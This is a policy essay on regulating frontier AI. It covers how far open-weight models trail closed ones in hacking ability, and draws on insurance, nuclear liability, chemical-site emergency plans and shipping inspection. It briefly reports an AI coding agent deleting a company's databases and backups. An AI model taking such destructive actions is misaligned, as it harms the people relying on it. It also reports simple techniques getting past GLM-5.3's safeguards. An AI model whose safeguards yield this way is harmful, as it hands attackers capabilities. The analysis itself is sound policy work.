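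Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in general ability between January and May 2026. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that several leading open-weight models had been roughly two to six months behind at release. The Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, and the American Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind.

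AISI tested models' hacking ability with 70 short tasks, allowing five attempts at each, and with longer simulated attacks on company networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On the main simulated network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, it matched a model almost seven months older. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. In the newest hacking estimate, published in October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's index.

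GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had rated Critical for hacking, began to reach customers on 3 September 2026. If the lags stay the same, open-weight models would match it at these dates:

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag | Match for Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months | January 2027 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | January to April 2027 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | March to April 2027 |
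| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 2 to 6 months | November 2026 to March 2027 |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | General ability of Chinese models | Up to 9 months | By June 2027 |

The nine-month figure assumes that American chip controls and better defences against distillation slow the Chinese companies down. The hacking estimates are the most relevant to Astra, but they may not stay accurate. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April.

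The true lag could be longer for several reasons. The online analysis *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also notes that some companies hosting open-weight models run them badly, which may exaggerate the gap on private benchmarks. Kimi K3's poor score on ExploitBench suggests that a model can be close on average and far behind on the hardest attacks. The lag is also counted from a closed model's release, but its developer has had it for longer, as OpenAI had Astra.

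In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In August Z.ai published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that also has strong cyberattack abilities. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of the paper's tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they cite a CAISI assessment that also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The restricted release therefore gave defenders a head start of four or five months.

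A head start helps defenders only if fixes reach people's computers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaw behind each fix and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. An attack could read a victim's files as soon as a web page loaded. A hospital that installs updates twice a year could miss most of a four-month head start.

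AISI's figures cover only hacking, and biological hazards may be worse because nobody can vaccinate a population against a new virus in a few months. The first Covid-19 vaccine to finish large trials and win authorisation in the West took about 11 months from publication of the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast.

### Should developers publish weights?

Open-weight models have large benefits. A clinic can run one on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and nobody else can change or withdraw that copy. This has mattered to businesses since an American order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 worldwide. The suspension raised doubts about the reliability of American AI services, according to South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. Open-weight models are also cheap, for attackers as well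 as legitimate users. One of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Supporters of open release also think it helps defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Closed models can also help defenders, as Mythos Preview did, but only those the developer approves.

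Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that at first only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, under a licence that permits almost any use. Two weeks of evaluation is useful for finding faults in the model, but it gives everyone else very little time to fix their software.

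The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving American developers the antitrust protection they want for cooperating on security if they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after an independent risk evaluation. The think tank wants these models to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones but safe enough to publish, and admits that the range may be narrow. An evaluator who wrongly passed a hosted model could ask the developer to withdraw it, but published weights could not be recalled.

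The harm a release adds depends on what people can already download. A model well behind the best open-weight model adds little, whatever its test score, while one far ahead could give attackers new capabilities. A regulator could compare a new model with the best open-weight one before publication, but it would also need a fixed limit, because small increases in capability add up across releases, as they do across updates to a single model.

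### Regulating products that travel

Regulators in other industries have ways to trace products after they leave the factory. Food companies put codes on each batch, and most must keep records of where their ingredients came from and where their products went. In early 2009, after investigators traced a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people to an American peanut processor, companies recalled more than 3,900 products, from crackers to ice cream. An open-weight model resembles the peanuts because many other companies build it into their products, but its developer has no list of who downloaded it. Recalls also rely on people wanting to get rid of the product, and somebody who downloaded a model for hacking wants to keep it.

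A developer can recall a model that runs on its own servers much faster than a food company can remove a product from stores, but the recall disrupts customers who depend on the model. In 2018, when American companies recalled some blood pressure pills that contained a probable carcinogen, the FDA told patients to keep taking them until they had a replacement, because stopping suddenly could be more dangerous. A government that orders a model offline could likewise give hospitals and utilities a few days to switch, unless the model was carrying out an attack.

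Aviation regulators can order repairs to aircraft that have already been sold. In January 2024, the day after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft until airlines had inspected them. These orders, called airworthiness directives, work because every aircraft has a registered owner, who cannot legally fly it until a mechanic has recorded the work. The developer of a hosted model needs no such register because it can repair the model for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version. Honest users may install it, which helps with accidental faults, but criminals will keep using the old version.

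Pesticide regulators act before a product leaves the manufacturer's control. In the United States, a company generally cannot sell a pesticide until the Environmental Protection Agency has registered it, and only certified users can buy the most hazardous ones. Acting early matters because a later ban does not remove what has already spread. The agency cancelled most uses of DDT in 1972, and traces are still in the soil. OpenAI voluntarily restricted buyers in a similar way when it released GPT-6 Cyber to a few vetted customers. None of the four AI laws requires approval before release, although the need is greatest for models with published weights.

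The closest equivalent to protecting model weights is protecting dangerous pathogens in laboratories. American rules require these laboratories to register, control who has access, keep inventories and report any theft or loss immediately, even if nobody has fallen ill. AI law could copy all of these requirements. Since the 1980s, the world's declared smallpox virus has been kept in two laboratories, one American and one Russian. But in 2017 Canadian researchers revealed that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, largely from DNA they had ordered by mail. Guarding the existing copies doesn't prevent someone from making another, which is also why securing weights gives a developer only a few months before others can build a similar model.

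### Emergency plans beyond the fence

The Seveso Directive provides for accidents that spread beyond the site. If the bleach factory were in the EU and kept a full rail car of chlorine on site, it would have to write an emergency plan for its own staff and give the local authorities the information they need to write an external one. The authorities then have two years to write the external plan, unless they conclude from the safety report that the site doesn't need one. Their plan names who can trigger it and who takes charge outside the site. It also covers how the emergency services get the alarm, what they do and what they tell the public. The authorities and the firm must test their plans at least every three years.

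People who could be affected by an accident must receive clear instructions on what to do, without having to ask, at least every five years. For chlorine, the advice is typically to go indoors, close the windows and wait for news. Basic information about every Seveso site must also be permanently available to the public, including online. The 1976 accident shows why these rules are needed. The cloud escaped on 10 July, but the company took more than a week to confirm that it contained dioxin, and the first families did not leave until 26 July.

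An AI counterpart would need to contain at least:

- the name of an official who can start the plan at any hour, and of someone at each developer who can stop its models;
- the events that trigger it, such as a theft of weights, an attack by agents, or a closed model reaching a threshold, which starts the countdown to an open-weight equivalent;
- a list of whom to warn, including software makers, hospitals, utilities and companies that sell synthetic DNA;
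- what each of them does next, for example installing urgent security updates within three days instead of thirty;
- plain advice for the public, such as updating phones and browsers at once, and calling relatives back on a known number if they ask for money.

The third item would let defenders prepare during the months of delay that a closed model's safeguards provide, instead of learning about a danger when the weights appear online. Drills, like reviews of a frontier safety framework, would have to happen much more often than every three years.

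Seveso's planners can draw a circle on a map around a tank to mark who is exposed, but a hacking model endangers anyone who runs software it can attack. An AI plan would therefore have to trace software and suppliers rather than measure distance. Some warnings would have to stay confidential until repairs were ready, because attackers can learn from them, as the Firefox tests showed.

California's Office of Emergency Services, which already receives developers' reports, would be well placed to plan for an emergency's effects outside the company, but the law doesn't require it to. British local authorities can charge a chemical site's operator for writing and testing the external emergency plan, and a state could charge a frontier developer in the same way. It would have more trouble collecting from a foreign company that had published its model's weights and had no office in the state.

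## Harms that are global and hard to insure

In many older industries, the firm or its insurer expects to pay for a disaster and so has a reason to prevent it. This creates some pressure to follow a safety plan even when no inspector has read it. The pressure is weaker for frontier AI, because the worst harms would cost more than any developer or insurer could pay and nobody can estimate how likely they are.

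### The boiler insurer's inspector

In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, and more than a thousand people died. The insurer Hartford Steam Boiler opened the next year and paid to inspect the boilers it covered, because an explosion would cost it more. Owners tolerated the inspections because the insurer could raise their premiums or cancel their policies. Many American states now accept an inspection by an insurer's licensed engineer in place of one by a state official.

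Insurers could do this because there were thousands of similar boilers, so they could estimate how many would burst in a year and which defects mattered. A burst boiler could wreck a factory and the houses next to it, but it would not ruin the insurer. Most factory owners also had enough to lose that they worried about lawsuits.

### Firms that cannot pay

The law often cannot make a firm pay for losses larger than its assets. Lawyers call a firm that could cause such losses judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) showed that these firms tend to take too little care, because they treat any loss larger than their assets as equal to those assets.

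Suppose a power company has $200 million and runs a plant where an accident would do $1 billion of damage. The chance of an accident is 1 per cent a year, and a safeguard costing $3 million a year would halve that chance.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly cost to everyone | $10 million | $5 million, plus $3 million for the safeguard |
| Expected yearly cost to the company | $2 million | $1 million, plus $3 million for the safeguard |

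The safeguard saves society $2 million a year and costs the company $2 million a year, so a company that considers only money will not buy it. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the company had more than $600 million in assets.

That assumes strict liability, under which the company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, a company that has taken proper care pays nothing, so the safeguard would save it the whole $2 million of expected liability, and assets above $300 million would be enough. But a court then has to decide what proper care is, and AI has few accepted standards.

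The company will not buy full insurance voluntarily either. A fair premium for $1 billion of cover would be $10 million a year, and four-fifths of that would pay for losses that the company could otherwise leave to its victims. Shavell found that compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. If the insurer can see the safeguard, it will cut the premium from $10 million to $5 million, and the company will spend the $3 million on it. If it cannot, the premium will be the same with or without the safeguard, and the company may even drop precautions that it would have taken to protect its own $200 million, such as training its operators better. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, reaches the same conclusion about compulsory cover and adds that requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets may shut out firms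 that ought to be allowed to operate.

Insurers could check whether an AI developer's test network is sealed off from the internet and who can copy a model's weights, but they could not easily check whether the model will refuse a persistent attacker next year. Compulsory insurance would therefore probably improve network and weight security, but it could weaken efforts to make models resist such attackers.

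### Which AI developers could pay?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) takes $20 billion as the most that private insurers could cover for one company, and concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves. Many AI start-ups plausibly could not on their mid-2025 finances, though OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money.

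Those finances are out of date. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that the largest developers can now cover many liabilities, but that specialist insurers put the developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars.

Trout concludes that a lack of assets is not the main reason developers take too little care. He puts more weight on the race for customers and on overconfident founders, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. He may be right about them, but he based the $20 billion on how much coverage insurers could sell, not on how much harm a model could do. Covid-19 cost the world economy trillions of dollars. If a model helped someone start a comparable pandemic, no developer could pay for the damage.

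### How nuclear power shared the bill

The nuclear industry faced a similar gap between possible harm and available money in 1957. The Brookhaven study estimated that the worst reactor accident would cause $7 billion in property damage, while private insurers were willing to cover $60 million. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of federal money and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million, 8 per cent of the study's estimate.

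The industry now provides most of the money. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current layers for an accident at one large reactor:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to about $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, 5 per cent more | About $0.8 billion |
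| Anything above $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No set amount |

Each owner pays only if an accident happens, which may be at another owner's plant, so utilities have an added financial reason to police one another. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so the pool would take more than six years to pay out in full. Under Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC can suspend or revoke the licence of a plant without adequate cover. No AI developer is licensed in this way, so a state that wanted to enforce compulsory insurance for AI would need some similar power.

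The system worked well in the one serious test it has had. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers had money ready for evacuated families at Three Mile Island by the time the governor advised pregnant women and parents of young children to leave. Some families later returned unspent money. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million.

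An accident on the scale of Fukushima would exceed the American cap on nuclear liability. The Fukushima meltdowns have done more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The American cap for a similar accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy, because owners don't have to insure against the worst losses. Supporters reply that victims would get money faster and more reliably than through ordinary lawsuits. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that a cap on liability does not limit the damage itself.

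Countries have found it harder to share the cost of accidents across borders. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, only the plant's operator is liable, whether or not it was at fault. Its liability is capped, it must carry insurance up to the cap, and the courts of one country hear the claims. The Soviet Union had joined neither convention when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986. Fallout led to restrictions on selling sheep from parts of Wales that lasted until 2012, and British taxpayers compensated the farmers. A newer treaty, in force since 2015, adds a shared international fund, but the NRC says the fund would currently provide only about $57 million for an accident in the United States.

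An AI pool would also have few members. With six, each would have to promise $2.5 billion to match the American reactor owners' $15 billion. The largest developers could probably afford it, and might watch one another more closely as a result. But reactor owners all run similar machines, while AI developers may differ in how careful they are, and a cautious one could reasonably refuse to cover damage caused by a reckless one.

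### The statutes' catastrophe and their fines

The American state laws mention large harms but attach small penalties to them:

| Law | Harm that counts | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
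| EU AI Act | "Systemic risk", with no number of deaths or amount of damage | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The fines punish a company for breaking the rules, such as by failing to follow its own framework, and victims have to sue separately for their losses. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which is a thousandth of the smallest property loss that counts as catastrophic under its law and 0.2 per cent of the $500 million in revenue at which a developer must write a framework. If the power company's $3 million safeguard were a commitment in such a framework, one fine would cost less than the safeguard, even if the state were certain to find out.

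The maximum European fine rises with turnover once a company's turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, which is enough to matter in its financial decisions, but the Commission would first have to find a violation.

The $500 million revenue threshold also fits badly with the judgment-proof problem, because the small developers it exempts are often the least able to pay for an accident. Revenue is a poor guide to assets, since a young company may have raised billions before it sells much. Still, if legislators exempt companies because they are small, liability will not reliably make up for the missing regulation.

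Breaking a framework could cost a large developer far more than the fine if someone is hurt and sues for negligence. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary AI standards already have legal force this way, because American courts consider what would have been reasonable, not just what is common. They cite a 1932 case in which a court held that a tugboat's lack of a working radio receiver was negligent, although many tugs had none. A developer that ignored its own published safeguards would give the victims' lawyers a strong argument. The victims would still have to show that the lapse caused the harm, which could be very hard if someone had secretly used the model to make a pathogen.

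### What insurers sell in 2026

In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them removes cover for injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation that arise from the technology, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that three insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Every ordinary American property and liability policy also excludes nuclear accidents, but the Price-Anderson pools cover those, and no comparable arrangement covers the claims that the AI exclusions remove.

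The market for new policies is small. Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re covers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist". Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objects to the exclusions and says it will advise clients to leave insurers that impose them. Most cyber insurers have promised to cover AI failures rather than exclude them, but Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a $5 million policy may pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

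Insurers' main worry is that one fault could hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a one in 100 chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay about $100 million a year, and if the losses are independent, claims will rarely exceed $130 million. Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, which has a one in 100 chance each year of a fault that costs every one of them $1 million. The average yearly cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in about 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. An executive at the broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company but not 10,000 related claims.

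If a coding model corrupted 10,000 companies' accounts by mistake, California's law would not treat the fault as catastrophic, even at a cost of $10 billion, because the model would not have helped with a weapon, committed an attack or a crime, or evaded anyone's control.

### Compulsory cover and public money

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed adapting the nuclear liability system to AI. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and they would have to carry insurance. The government would cover uninsurable risks. In a comparison with nuclear insurance, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns that parties may dispute what counts as an "AI incident", a problem that rarely arises with reactor leaks.

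In a 2025 paper, Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, favours requiring a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of catastrophe cover. The policy could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, and developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover at an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the sum insured, compared with about 0.3 per cent for nuclear plants. He expects insurers to refuse to cover more than $500 million, so the developers would have to set up a mutual insurer, or the government would have to force insurance companies to form a pool.

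He expects such an insurer to act as a private regulator. American Nuclear Insurers, the only seller of the $500 million policies, employs nuclear engineers who inspect plants and help set the premiums. INPO's ratings also help set premiums at the industry's mutual insurer. Nuclear insurers priced meltdowns without a record of them, so a lack of data does not make insurance impossible. But their engineers can examine how a reactor would fail, and nobody can do that yet for a frontier model.

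Trout also thinks the arrangement could backfire under a negligence rule. Courts usually judge a firm against the industry's normal practice, so an insurer that covers every developer might not want that practice to become stricter, because more of its customers would then count as negligent. This is one reason he favours strict liability.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, relies more on the courts. In 2024 he proposed that when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have been catastrophic, the court should add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. If an intrusion cost its victim $10 million but had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the court might add $100 million. The developer would pay for a catastrophe in advance, while it still had the money. But a court could hardly estimate that chance, and the Supreme Court has said that punitive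 damages of ten or more times the actual loss will seldom be constitutional. Trout reports that Weil also wants insurance to pay only after a developer has used up its own assets. That would preserve the developer's reason to be careful, which ordinary insurance weakens by paying first.

Kierans and colleagues would keep developers responsible for what others do with their models. They write that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate. Their position is nearly the opposite of Ball's proposal to protect certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Kierans and colleagues also suggest that a liability cap could reward developers for voluntarily adopting strict standards. Price-Anderson is a weak precedent for such a voluntary arrangement, because American power reactors must have the cover to operate.

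Some in the industry want the government to share the cost, as it does for terrorism. After the September 2001 attacks, insurers began to exclude terrorism, and in 2002 Congress required them to offer cover and promised to pay part of the largest losses. A similar promise to AI developers would help victims, but it would also be a subsidy unless the government charged each developer according to its risk. Trout has proposed such a charge, but to set it, an official would have to judge which developers are more dangerous, and insurers can't set a price because they can't make that judgment.

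### Losses of a few million dollars

Insurance is much more promising for ordinary failures. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the databases and backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. The newest surviving copy was three months old. An insurer could have refused cover until the company limited what the agent's password allowed and stored a copy where the agent could not reach it, much as a boiler inspector insists on a working safety valve. The insurer could not have relied on standard cyber wording, which is written for intruders, because the agent had a valid password.

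Before covering an AI system, insurers often run simulations to measure how often it makes mistakes. Hindustan Times calls this a "de facto audit". An insurer loses money if the audit is wrong, so it has a stronger incentive to be accurate than an auditor who is paid a fee either way. It also sees claims from many customers, including claims for failures that they would not publish.

Companies may hide problems from their insurers. The investor David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that an insurer could use a safety problem reported under September's voluntary White House accord to refuse to cover executives against lawsuits. That would give the accord some force, but it would also give executives a reason to discourage staff from reporting problems.

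Precautions against mid-sized losses can prevent much larger ones when the danger is an AI agent with too much access. An insurer that made a developer isolate its test networks to avoid a $50 million claim would also reduce the chance of a billion-dollar attack. The same incentive would do little to reduce the risk from biological weapons, because a model's help with a pathogen would probably lead either to no claim or to losses far above any policy's limit.

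## Fixed sites, movable development and the choice of jurisdiction

Fines and compulsory insurance work only if a government can enforce them against the company. This is easy with refineries because they are fixed in place. In August 2024 Chevron announced that it would move its headquarters from California to Houston, but its refineries at Richmond and El Segundo stayed in California, where state inspectors enforce their safety plans. They remained subject to the refinery rules that California had tightened in 2017, five years after a fire at Richmond. An owner can close a refinery, as Phillips 66 did in Los Angeles in 2025, but that also ends the hazard.

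An AI developer could train a model in one country, employ its researchers in a second, register in a third and sell in all of them. Some critics conclude that strict rules will only drive developers to places with weaker rules.

### What a developer can move

Model weights are the easiest to move, because a developer with a fast connection can copy them to another country in under an hour. A company can change its legal seat with a shareholder vote and some paperwork, and it can open or close a service to a country by changing a setting on its servers. Staff take longer to move, but companies do relocate them. In 2025 Manus, a company that builds AI agents, moved its headquarters and core engineers from China to Singapore. When Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry said it would review the sale, so the move had not put Manus entirely out of China's reach.

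The largest data centres are much harder to move, because each needs as much electricity as a city and takes years to plan and connect. But a developer can rent one elsewhere. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives in their suitcases, to train a model on rented Nvidia servers and get around American limits on chip sales to China. According to Lau and colleagues, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on this kind of renting in November 2026.

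Customers don't move at all. A developer that wants European or Californian revenue has to sell there, wherever it trains its models.

### Threats and moves

Companies have often warned that they might leave, and have sometimes kept products back:

| Case | What the company did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the EU, 2023 | Sam Altman said it might stop operating there if it could not comply with the AI Act | He said two days later that it had no plans to leave |
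| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | Launched in 180 countries but not in the EU | Reached the EU about two months later |
| Apple's AI features for the iPhone, 2024 | Withheld them from the EU | Most arrived in spring 2025 |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images, 2024 | Licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | Llama 4's licence, in April 2025, still did |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Meta refused to sign; xAI signed only the safety chapter | The AI Act still binds both |
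| OpenAI and California, 2025 | Executives reportedly discussed leaving during a dispute over the company's restructuring | OpenAI promised the attorney general that it would stay |

Most of the withheld products arrived within a year, and safety rules for frontier models had little to do with the delays. Google was answering questions from Ireland's data protection regulator, Apple blamed competition law, and Meta complained mainly about rules on using Europeans' data. Manus and the engineers with the suitcases did move across borders, but they were seeking chips and investment.

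This is fairly good evidence that light duties don't drive developers away. It is weaker evidence about heavy duties, since all of these cases came before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. A licensing requirement that delayed a model by six months would give a developer a much stronger reason to leave.

A threat to leave a state can still defeat a rule there if legislators believe it, even when no company moves. OpenAI opposed California's 2024 safety bill partly by warning that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a similar argument made in December 2026 by Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group. He said that conflicting state rules might lead some services to withdraw from the strictest states.

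### Ships that choose their flag

For a century, shipowners have been able to choose their regulator. They can register a vessel in almost any country, and that country, the flag State, is responsible for its safety. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the largest registries, although few of the owners live there. Shipping should therefore be a good test of whether self-written safety plans are still useful when companies can choose their regulator.

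The International Safety Management (ISM) Code requires a plan anyway. According to *MSIS 2 International Management Code for the Safe Operation of Ships*, from Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, each company develops its own system to meet the Code's broad objectives. The Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *International Safety Management (ISM) Code* lists the required contents, including operating procedures, lines of authority between ship and shore, accident reporting, emergency plans and internal audits.

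The flag State, or a private body acting for it, audits the company's office and issues it a certificate, then audits and certifies each ship. When a ship changes flag, auditors can issue an interim certificate valid for up to six months, after checking that the officers know the safety management system and that the company plans to audit the ship within three months.

The Code became compulsory for the first types of ship in July 1998. The European Union acted earlier, after the ferry *Estonia* sank in the Baltic in 1994, killing 852 people. From July 1996 it applied the Code to passenger ferries that carried vehicles on regular services to its ports, whatever their flag. Operators could have registered their ferries in Panama, but the Code would still have applied to any that ran regularly to Stockholm.

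### Inspection in port

Port-state control does the same for other ships. The country where a foreign ship docks checks whether the ship meets international rules, and can hold it there until the owner fixes the faults. In 1982, fourteen European countries voluntarily agreed to coordinate their inspections, according to a press release from the organisation that coordinates them in Europe and Canada (Paris MoU, 2026). The arrangement now has 27 members.

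The inspector does not audit the company's safety plan, which may be in a language the inspector can't read. Paris MoU's *Guidelines for the Port State Control Officer on the ISM Code* (2025) describe a less direct method:

1. The inspector checks that the ship carries valid certificates, and can detain it if they are missing or out of date.
2. The inspector examines the ship itself, for example whether fire doors close and lifeboats work.
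3. If there are defects, the inspector judges whether they show that the company's safety system is failing.
4. If so, the company has three months to correct the system. If the failure is serious, the ship stays in port until the flag State has audited it.

An owner can postpone the judgement in the third step of this method for up to six months by changing the ship's flag, because inspectors skip that step for a ship with an interim certificate. Inspectors can still detain the ship for the defects themselves.

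In 2025 inspectors made 16,474 inspections, found faults in 9,879 of them and detained ships 688 times, or in 4.18 per cent of inspections, according to Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They also banned 19 ships from ports in the region, usually for repeated detentions. The results for individual flags differ enormously:

| Flag | Inspections in 2025 | Detentions | Share detained | Three-year rating |
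|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 364 | 6 | 1.6% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 1,657 | 55 | 3.3% | White |
| Liberia | 2,221 | 105 | 4.7% | White |
| Panama | 1,891 | 103 | 5.4% | White |
| Comoros | 89 | 21 | 23.6% | Black |
| Tanzania | 85 | 24 | 28.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 35 | 12 | 34.3% | Black |

The three big registries do worse than Denmark but far better than the lowest-ranked flags, partly because a registry that lets its standards slip makes its customers' ships slower and more expensive to run. Ships with a low-risk profile, which requires a white-listed flag, can go two years or more between routine inspections, while high-risk ships face one about every six months.

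The inspectors also rate the private bodies that certify ships for flag States. RINA, the society that French courts convicted over the *Erika*, now has the highest rating. Inspectors held it responsible for faults in only 25 detentions across 6,878 inspections over three years. California could rate its verification organisations similarly, by counting the serious faults later found in models they have passed.

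Port-state control has not made shipping uniformly safe. Detention rates are well above their pre-pandemic level, and failures of the safety management system are the most common deficiency. Tokyo MOU, which coordinates inspections in Asia and the Pacific, also reports persistently high numbers of detentions for such failures. These figures show that many companies' plans don't work on board and that inspectors can discover this without reading the plans.

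Inspectors' standards may differ too. The U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026) gives 77 detentions in 8,999 examinations, a rate about a fifth of Europe's. Ships calling at U.S. ports may be in better condition, or U.S. inspectors may be less strict about detaining them.

The worst gap concerns ships that never dock. The Paris organisation complains of substandard vessels that pass along its members' coasts without stopping, some under false flags. In December 2024 Finnish authorities boarded one such tanker, the *Eagle S*, which they suspected of cutting a power cable with its anchor, and inspectors found 32 deficiencies. A Helsinki court later dismissed the criminal case against the ship's officers because the damage had happened outside Finland's territorial waters.

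### Drilling rigs that change countries

Mobile drilling rigs are a better comparison for AI development than cargo ships, because they do their dangerous work wherever they are moored. Self-propelled rigs of 500 gross tonnage or more must follow the ISM Code on international voyages. Britain goes further by requiring the owner of a mobile rig, whatever the rig's flag, to get the regulator to accept a safety case before the rig operates in British waters.

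The Deepwater Horizon flew the flag of the Marshall Islands and worked in American waters, where no such rule applied. After the 2010 blowout, the US Coast Guard's investigation criticised the Marshall Islands for leaving safety inspections to classification societies without enough checking of its own.

The British rule was not enough to make rigs safe. In December 2009 gas surged up the pipe of another Transocean rig in the British North Sea, after the crew had relied on a successful pressure test and stopped watching for leaks. Transocean warned its North Sea crews, but the presidential commission on the Gulf disaster found that the lesson never reached the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, whose well blew out four months later. Lessons learned under one country's safety plan may not reach the company's rigs elsewhere, which is a reason for AI laws to cover the whole company as well as each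 model it sells locally.

### Where to attach the duties for AI

A government can attach a developer's duties to the market, the company or the data centre:

| Duty attached to | Shipping equivalent | What it reaches | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a market | Port-state control | Any model sold there, wherever its developer is | Stay out of the market, or use the model only internally |
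| The company | Flag State | All its models, including unreleased ones | Move the legal seat and the staff |
| Data centres | A rig's location | Large training runs on that territory | Rent computing power elsewhere |

The EU AI Act bases its jurisdiction mainly on where a model is supplied. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, and a company based elsewhere must first appoint a representative in the EU. California's SB 53 does not require a developer to be based in the state. The US Supreme Court gave some support to state laws that reach companies elsewhere in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. That case concerned a product sold in California, so a duty that governs how a Texas company tests a model in Texas is easier to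 challenge.

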